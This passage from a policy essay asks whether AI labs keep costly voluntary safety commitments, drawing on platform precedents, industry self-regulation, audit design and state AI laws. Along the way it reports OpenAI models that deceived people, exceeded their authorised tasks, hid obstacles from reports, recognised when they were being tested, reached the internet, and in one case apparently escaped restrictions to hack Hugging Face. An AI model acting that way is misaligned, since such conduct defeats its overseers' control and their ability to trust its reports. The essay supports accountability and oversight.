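The argument has some merit. If one of five equally advanced labs stops, the other four will probably build similar models soon afterwards, and the one that stopped will have less influence over how the industry behaves. But Anthropic also had strong rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. Competition was the most foreseeable reason to break it, so a promise that Anthropic would drop because of competition never offered much assurance. In the meantime, the promise may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and win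 customers who cared about safety.

Critics made a similar complaint in a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, but they are unlikely to agree about when a lab should pause, so the number of signatures is weak evidence on that question.

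Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading labs if it had kept the promise. Dropping the promise lost the company some trust, but no regulator could object. The policy was public, so anyone could see the change. Outsiders had a much harder time judging whether Anthropic had been close to having to pause under the old policy, because the company ran most of the relevant tests itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a dangerous model must have before release. In April 2025, OpenAI included an exception before it needed one, allowing itself to adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

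A safeguard prevents less harm when people can get the same help elsewhere, just as removing a fraudster prevents less harm when the fraudster can move to another platform. So even a lab that cares only about the public can be right to relax its safeguards somewhat.

Several labs could use this reasoning to relax their safeguards in turn. Suppose three labs each refuse 99% of requests for help with a dangerous weapon, and a fourth refuses 50%. The first lab relaxes to 90% and is still much stricter than the fourth. The other two then cite both labs to justify relaxing too. Each step can satisfy a rule like OpenAI's while the total amount of dangerous help keeps growing. Because OpenAI itself decides whether its conditions hold, outsiders are protected mainly by its duty to announce an adjustment. OpenAI gave up nothing by adopting the clause, and no law required the company to limit it. In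 August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

### Models and training runs that labs held back

In September 2026, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

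The decision came when OpenAI's revenue was barely growing and a new model might have helped. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, hardly changed from two months earlier. The cost was still probably modest, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Safety also conflicted less with OpenAI's commercial interests here than it did with Meta's over scam adverts. A business that gives an AI model access to its files doesn't want one that lies or exceeds its instructions, so a bad release could have driven away paying customers. And OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits over harm to users, as well as criticism of how it had handled accounts that its software flagged. But none of this required OpenAI to shelve the model, and a company that cared only about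 launching on time could have played down the test results.

Outsiders can't repeat the tests on a model that OpenAI never released, but they can examine its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported that this model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested in the system card, the safety report released with it. Such awareness makes good results harder to trust, even when the company reports them honestly.

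OpenAI also paused work on its models twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the second pause and new controls, including a system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds.

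The September pause lasted about 3% of a year. That is a real cost for a company racing to release new models, though OpenAI hasn't put a figure on it, and its engineers could have used some of the idle computers for other work. No court or regulator is known to have ordered either pause. But a security failure prompted the second, and continuing without repairs could have led to a much more expensive incident, so OpenAI could plausibly have chosen a short pause for purely selfish reasons. Anthropic's old promise was more demanding because it had no time limit and would have applied even if rivals were about to overtake the company.

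Outsiders know about the September pause mainly from OpenAI's own account. To confirm it, a regulator, unlike the public, could ask for records of how much computing power the company used during those days.

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same model without all of those safeguards.

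Blocking some of Fable's abilities costs Anthropic sales to people who need them and can't get approval, and it irritates legitimate users whom Fable refuses by mistake. But the company can still sell the model's other abilities to everyone, so it gives up far less than it would by withholding the model. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable first among the models it compared, which suggests the safeguards did little damage to its general appeal.

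Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful. A major cyberattack using its model would harm its business and invite regulation, and governments were watching closely. Still, a less cautious company could have sold the unrestricted model to anyone who paid. Independent researchers can test part of the arrangement by sending Fable dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. They would need access to Anthropic's records to find out how carefully it vets applicants for Mythos.

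## Whether the platform record shows what AI labs will do

Outsiders see only part of how any AI lab tests its models. They can look instead at what other technology companies did when safety was expensive, and ask whether AI labs are likely to do the same. The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Online platforms had safety tools that worked, and enforced them weakly.
2. The main cause was that enforcement would have cost revenue, growth or speed.
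3. AI labs' own safety measures carry costs of the same kind.
4. Nothing else at the labs reliably outweighs those costs.

If all four are true, outsiders can expect labs to keep voluntary measures that cost little, but should not rely on labs to keep expensive ones.

### How much the platform cases support

The first premise is true of some platforms and some tools. Meta kept selling adverts to companies it thought were probably fraudulent, and it waited years to give all teenagers the private accounts that five of its departments had recommended. But Google and Meta searched for child abuse images on a huge scale when no law required it. Leaks and lawsuits reveal more failures than successes, so nobody knows which pattern is more common. The platform cases are therefore better evidence of what a lab might do than of what most labs will do.

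The evidence that cost was the main cause is strongest for Meta's adverts. An employee gave lost revenue as the reason for not punishing Chinese agencies, and the threat of fines in Taiwan was enough to make Meta verify its advertisers there. Cost does not seem to have been the main cause in the case of StopNCII, which many companies took years to join although joining would have cost them almost no revenue.

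StopNCII also counts against the conclusion that companies reliably adopt cheap measures, because companies were slow to join it. A company needs some reason to act even when acting is cheap, and these companies lost almost nothing by waiting. It seems better to conclude that a voluntary measure is reliable when the lab would lose more by dropping it than by keeping it. This means a cheap measure can lapse through neglect, and an expensive one can survive if dropping it would hurt the lab enough.

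### What safety measures cost a lab

Each way platforms left tools unused has a possible counterpart at an AI lab. OpenAI's watermark is the only real lab example in the table, and the others are hypothetical.

| On a platform | At an AI lab | What the lab avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | Rivals lock down their model weights and this lab does not | Slower work for its researchers |
| Left out at launch | An AI agent goes on sale before the software that monitors it is ready | Months of delay |
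| Threshold set very high | A misuse classifier blocks only requests that are almost certainly about building a weapon | Complaints from honest users |
| Tested and set aside | A trial shows that a less flattering chatbot is better for users, who then return less often | Lower engagement |
| Flagged without action | A model fails a release test and an executive overrules the result | A missed launch date |
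| Built and kept back | A finished text watermark stays unreleased | Customers switching to a rival |

Unlike Meta, AI labs earn very little from the worst offenders. Someone planning a biological attack pays no more for a chatbot than any other subscriber, so a lab loses almost nothing by closing the account.

A misuse classifier hurts a lab's business mostly by refusing honest users. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people who want to build a weapon. With a low confidence threshold, the classifier blocks 99 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 100,000 honest questions. With a higher threshold, it blocks 60 dangerous questions and about 1,000 honest ones. Raising the threshold therefore lets through 39 more dangerous questions and about 99,000 more honest ones. The lab will hear from some of the honest users it refuses,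 but it may never find out what people did with the 39 dangerous answers.

The higher threshold could still be right, since students and doctors need answers too. That depends on how dangerous those 39 answers are, but a lab that cared only about complaints would choose the higher threshold without checking.

Delay probably costs a lab more than it costs a platform. A person who quits Facebook leaves friends behind, whereas a business can often switch AI models easily. A lab that spends two extra months on testing may therefore lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

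Business customers want models that follow instructions, which also gives labs a reason to be careful. The third premise is therefore mostly false for this kind of safety work. But customers pay for protection against harm to themselves. A bank that uses an AI agent has little reason to ask whether the same model helped a stranger with a pathogen, and it may want fewer checks on its agent if they slow the work. A flattering consumer chatbot may harm the same users who keep coming back to it.

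AI labs' costs resemble the platforms' when a safety measure protects outsiders, delays a release or makes a product less appealing, but not when the measure also gives customers what they want.

### What a lab would lose in a catastrophe

The best objection to the fourth premise is that a catastrophe would also ruin the lab that caused it. Meta could easily afford the penalties it expected over scam adverts, but a lab whose model helped someone start an epidemic might not survive.

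But a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose a delay costs $C$ and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by $\Delta$. The catastrophe would cost the lab $K$ and everyone together $H$. If the delay costs society the same as it costs the lab, then

$$\text{the lab gains from waiting if } \Delta K > C, \qquad \text{society gains if } \Delta H > C$$

Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out a lab worth $500 billion and do $10 trillion of damage, and a delay costs $2 billion. The lab gains from waiting only if the delay lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points, while society gains from any reduction above 0.02 points. A delay that lowers the risk by 0.1 points would save society an expected $10 billion but the lab only $0.5 billion, which is less than the delay costs, so a lab that considers only money will release the model.

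These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the damage exceeds what the company is worth. The objection still has some force, because a lab with $500 billion at stake has a selfish reason to adopt any cheap measure that clearly lowers the risk. Its executives might also die in a large enough catastrophe, a loss that $K$ does not include.

A lab's decision depends on its executives' estimate of $\Delta$. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe on this scale, so they have no record of past losses to correct an optimistic estimate. xAI rated the risk of sexualised deepfakes as low even though users were already complaining about them.

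Competition lowers $\Delta$ as well. If a rival will release a similar model next month, waiting prevents less harm. One lab's disaster could also bring strict rules for all labs, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful while it avoids the expense. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this as a general problem of self-regulation, because the whole industry often suffers when one company fails.

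### Founders, staff and reputation

Some labs began with safety as a purpose. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly out of concern about safety. People with these motives may accept losses that a company interested only in profit would not.

The same motives can justify moving faster. Leaders who believe they are more careful than their rivals will think the world is safer if they stay ahead, and Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its commitments to pause. They may be right. But the argument supports dropping the very safety measures that slow a lab down, so a lab's sincere concern for safety is poor evidence that it will keep them.

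Employees can resign or speak out, which probably puts more pressure on a lab than on a platform, because labs depend on researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. But a resignation is a vague warning. The senior departures at xAI in December 2025, for example, didn't reveal that Grok's image filters were weak.

Speaking out is more useful to outsiders, and California has protected some of it since the start of 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) bans developers of the largest models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must meet a high standard of proof that it would have dismissed them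 anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) referred to employees without this limit. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A sales manager who learns that an executive overruled a failed test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may not apply because overruling a test may not be illegal. The act protects reports to the authorities and within the company, but not to journalists, who revealed most of what the public knows about Meta's thresholds.

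Concern for reputation mainly affects decisions that people can see. Researchers could count Grok's images because @Grok posted them in public. But the public normally can't see when a chatbot helps a malicious user or a manager raises a threshold. Labs have some reasons for caution that platforms lacked, but none seems to be a reliable reason to use a safety measure that is expensive, protects outsiders and operates out of sight.

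### What happened when other industries policed themselves

Labs could also agree on common standards and press any that fall short. The American chemical industry tried this in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to join the programme.

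Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices, such as continually reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. One board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members of the programme cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

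King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit ($E^*$) and subtracted this from what it did emit ($E$):

$$\text{relative emissions} = E - E^*$$

A positive result means a plant is dirtier than similar plants, so a large company does not look bad merely because it makes more chemicals.

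Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier, larger or better known. Members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed improvement down. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

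Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress even if the programme had achieved nothing. Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The industry replied that it had since modernised the programme and added mandatory security rules with outside verification.

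American nuclear operators seem to have done better. Their industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), assesses its members' plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, INPO gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

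Rees gave three reasons for the difference: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the regulator was a "gorilla in the closet" that could punish an operator who ignored its peers. The AI industry also has only a few leading companies, but they compete fiercely. The main penalty for breaking the new AI safety laws in California and New York is a fine, which is much weaker than a shutdown.

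King and Lenox use the two cases to suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose penalties. Such people are scarce in AI, and labs want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises governments on how to check labs' claims. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and an adviser to the project had joined OpenAI, though another writer had joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents.

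### Evidence that would justify trust

Many of the platforms' failures came after detection, so informed outsiders would need to know what a lab does with its warnings. One useful figure is the share of flags the lab acts on. The lab would have to report this share for fixed ranges of scores, because otherwise it could raise the share by changing what counts as a flag. Suppose 1,000 conversations score above 50% for dangerous misuse, 100 of them score above 95%, and the lab acts only on those 100. Its share is 10% if it counts every score above 50% as a flag, and 100% if it counts only scores above 95%.

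Outsiders also need to know who sets the threshold. A dated record of each change, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, would show whether a lab raised its threshold just after the growth team complained. It would also help a lab show that it had a good reason for a change, such as a test in which the classifier blocked too many medical questions.

A lab's own figures can't reveal the cases that its software never flagged, or prove that anyone acted properly on the rest. An auditor can check by planting cases, for example by opening ordinary accounts and sending messages like those of a user planning an attack. If the lab handles all $n$ planted cases correctly, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on similar cases is below

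$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 14% for 20 cases and 3% for 100. The lab must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or it could treat them differently, much as Meta's staff in Japan deleted the scam adverts that regulators were likely to find. The auditor should also plant harmless cases, because otherwise a lab that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

For release tests, the most informative document is a record of every time someone released a model despite a failed test or a safety team's objection. An empty record could be a good sign, or it could mean that the tests were too easy or that staff had stopped objecting. An auditor would have to read it alongside the test results.

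The person who makes the final decision should not have a bonus or career that depends on growth. At Meta, the growth team's view prevailed in a 2020 disagreement about private accounts for teenagers. But an independent safety chief is of little use if the chief executive can reverse their decisions without leaving a record.

Labs can reasonably object to publishing every detail, because exact thresholds would help attackers stay just below them. They could give the details to an auditor and publish only a summary. This evidence is more useful for judging measures that a lab uses every day than for judging a promise to pause, which nobody can test until the lab has a strong reason to break it.

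### What the law requires from labs now

SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar.

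| Evidence | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags acted on | Not required | Not required, but a state office can add reporting duties |
| Who sets the threshold | The framework must describe how the lab decides that a model is dangerous, and its internal governance, but need not name anyone | The same, "in detail" |
| Tests with planted cases | Not required, though the lab must describe how it uses outside assessors | The same |
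| Record of overrides | Not required, though the lab must describe how it reviews risks before release | The same |
| Decision-maker not judged on growth | Not required | Not required |

Neither law directly requires any of the five, but both make some of a lab's promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a fine of up to $1 million in California. New York's limit is the same for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike Responsible Care, these laws let a public official take a company to court. But as in Responsible Care, each company largely chooses its own targets, and can weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The laws could also discourage clear commitments, because a lab has less to fear from a vague promise than from a precise one.

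The fines are small for the largest labs. OpenAI's revenue is reportedly about $50 billion a year, or roughly $1 million every ten minutes. A lab that expected a delay to cost it $2 billion would not wait just to avoid such a fine, although it might care about the publicity.

Both laws also cover only extreme harm. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. Suicides and shootings like those in the lawsuits against OpenAI fall outside this definition, and some attacks by AI systems apparently do too. When OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law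 didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. A lab that trained a powerful model efficiently could stay below $10^{26}$ operations and have none of these duties for that model. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

Illinois goes further on verification. In July 2026 it became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the audits begin in 2028 and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The Illinois auditor checks whether a lab follows its own framework, so a lab with weak rules can pass.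 But if the framework promised a record of overrides, the auditor would have to check for one.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require any of the five either. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The act requires the companies with the most advanced models to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is close to planting cases, but it tests the model more than the people who handle its warnings. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported in 2025 that the Commission could enforce the act's rules from 2026 for new models and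 from 2027 for existing ones.

Detailed rules might not have worked better. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular classifier score into law, but a weaker reason not to require labs to report the share of flags they act on or a record of overrides, since they could report both whatever technology they used. New York's new office could ask for them without another vote in the legislature, because the RAISE Act lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency.
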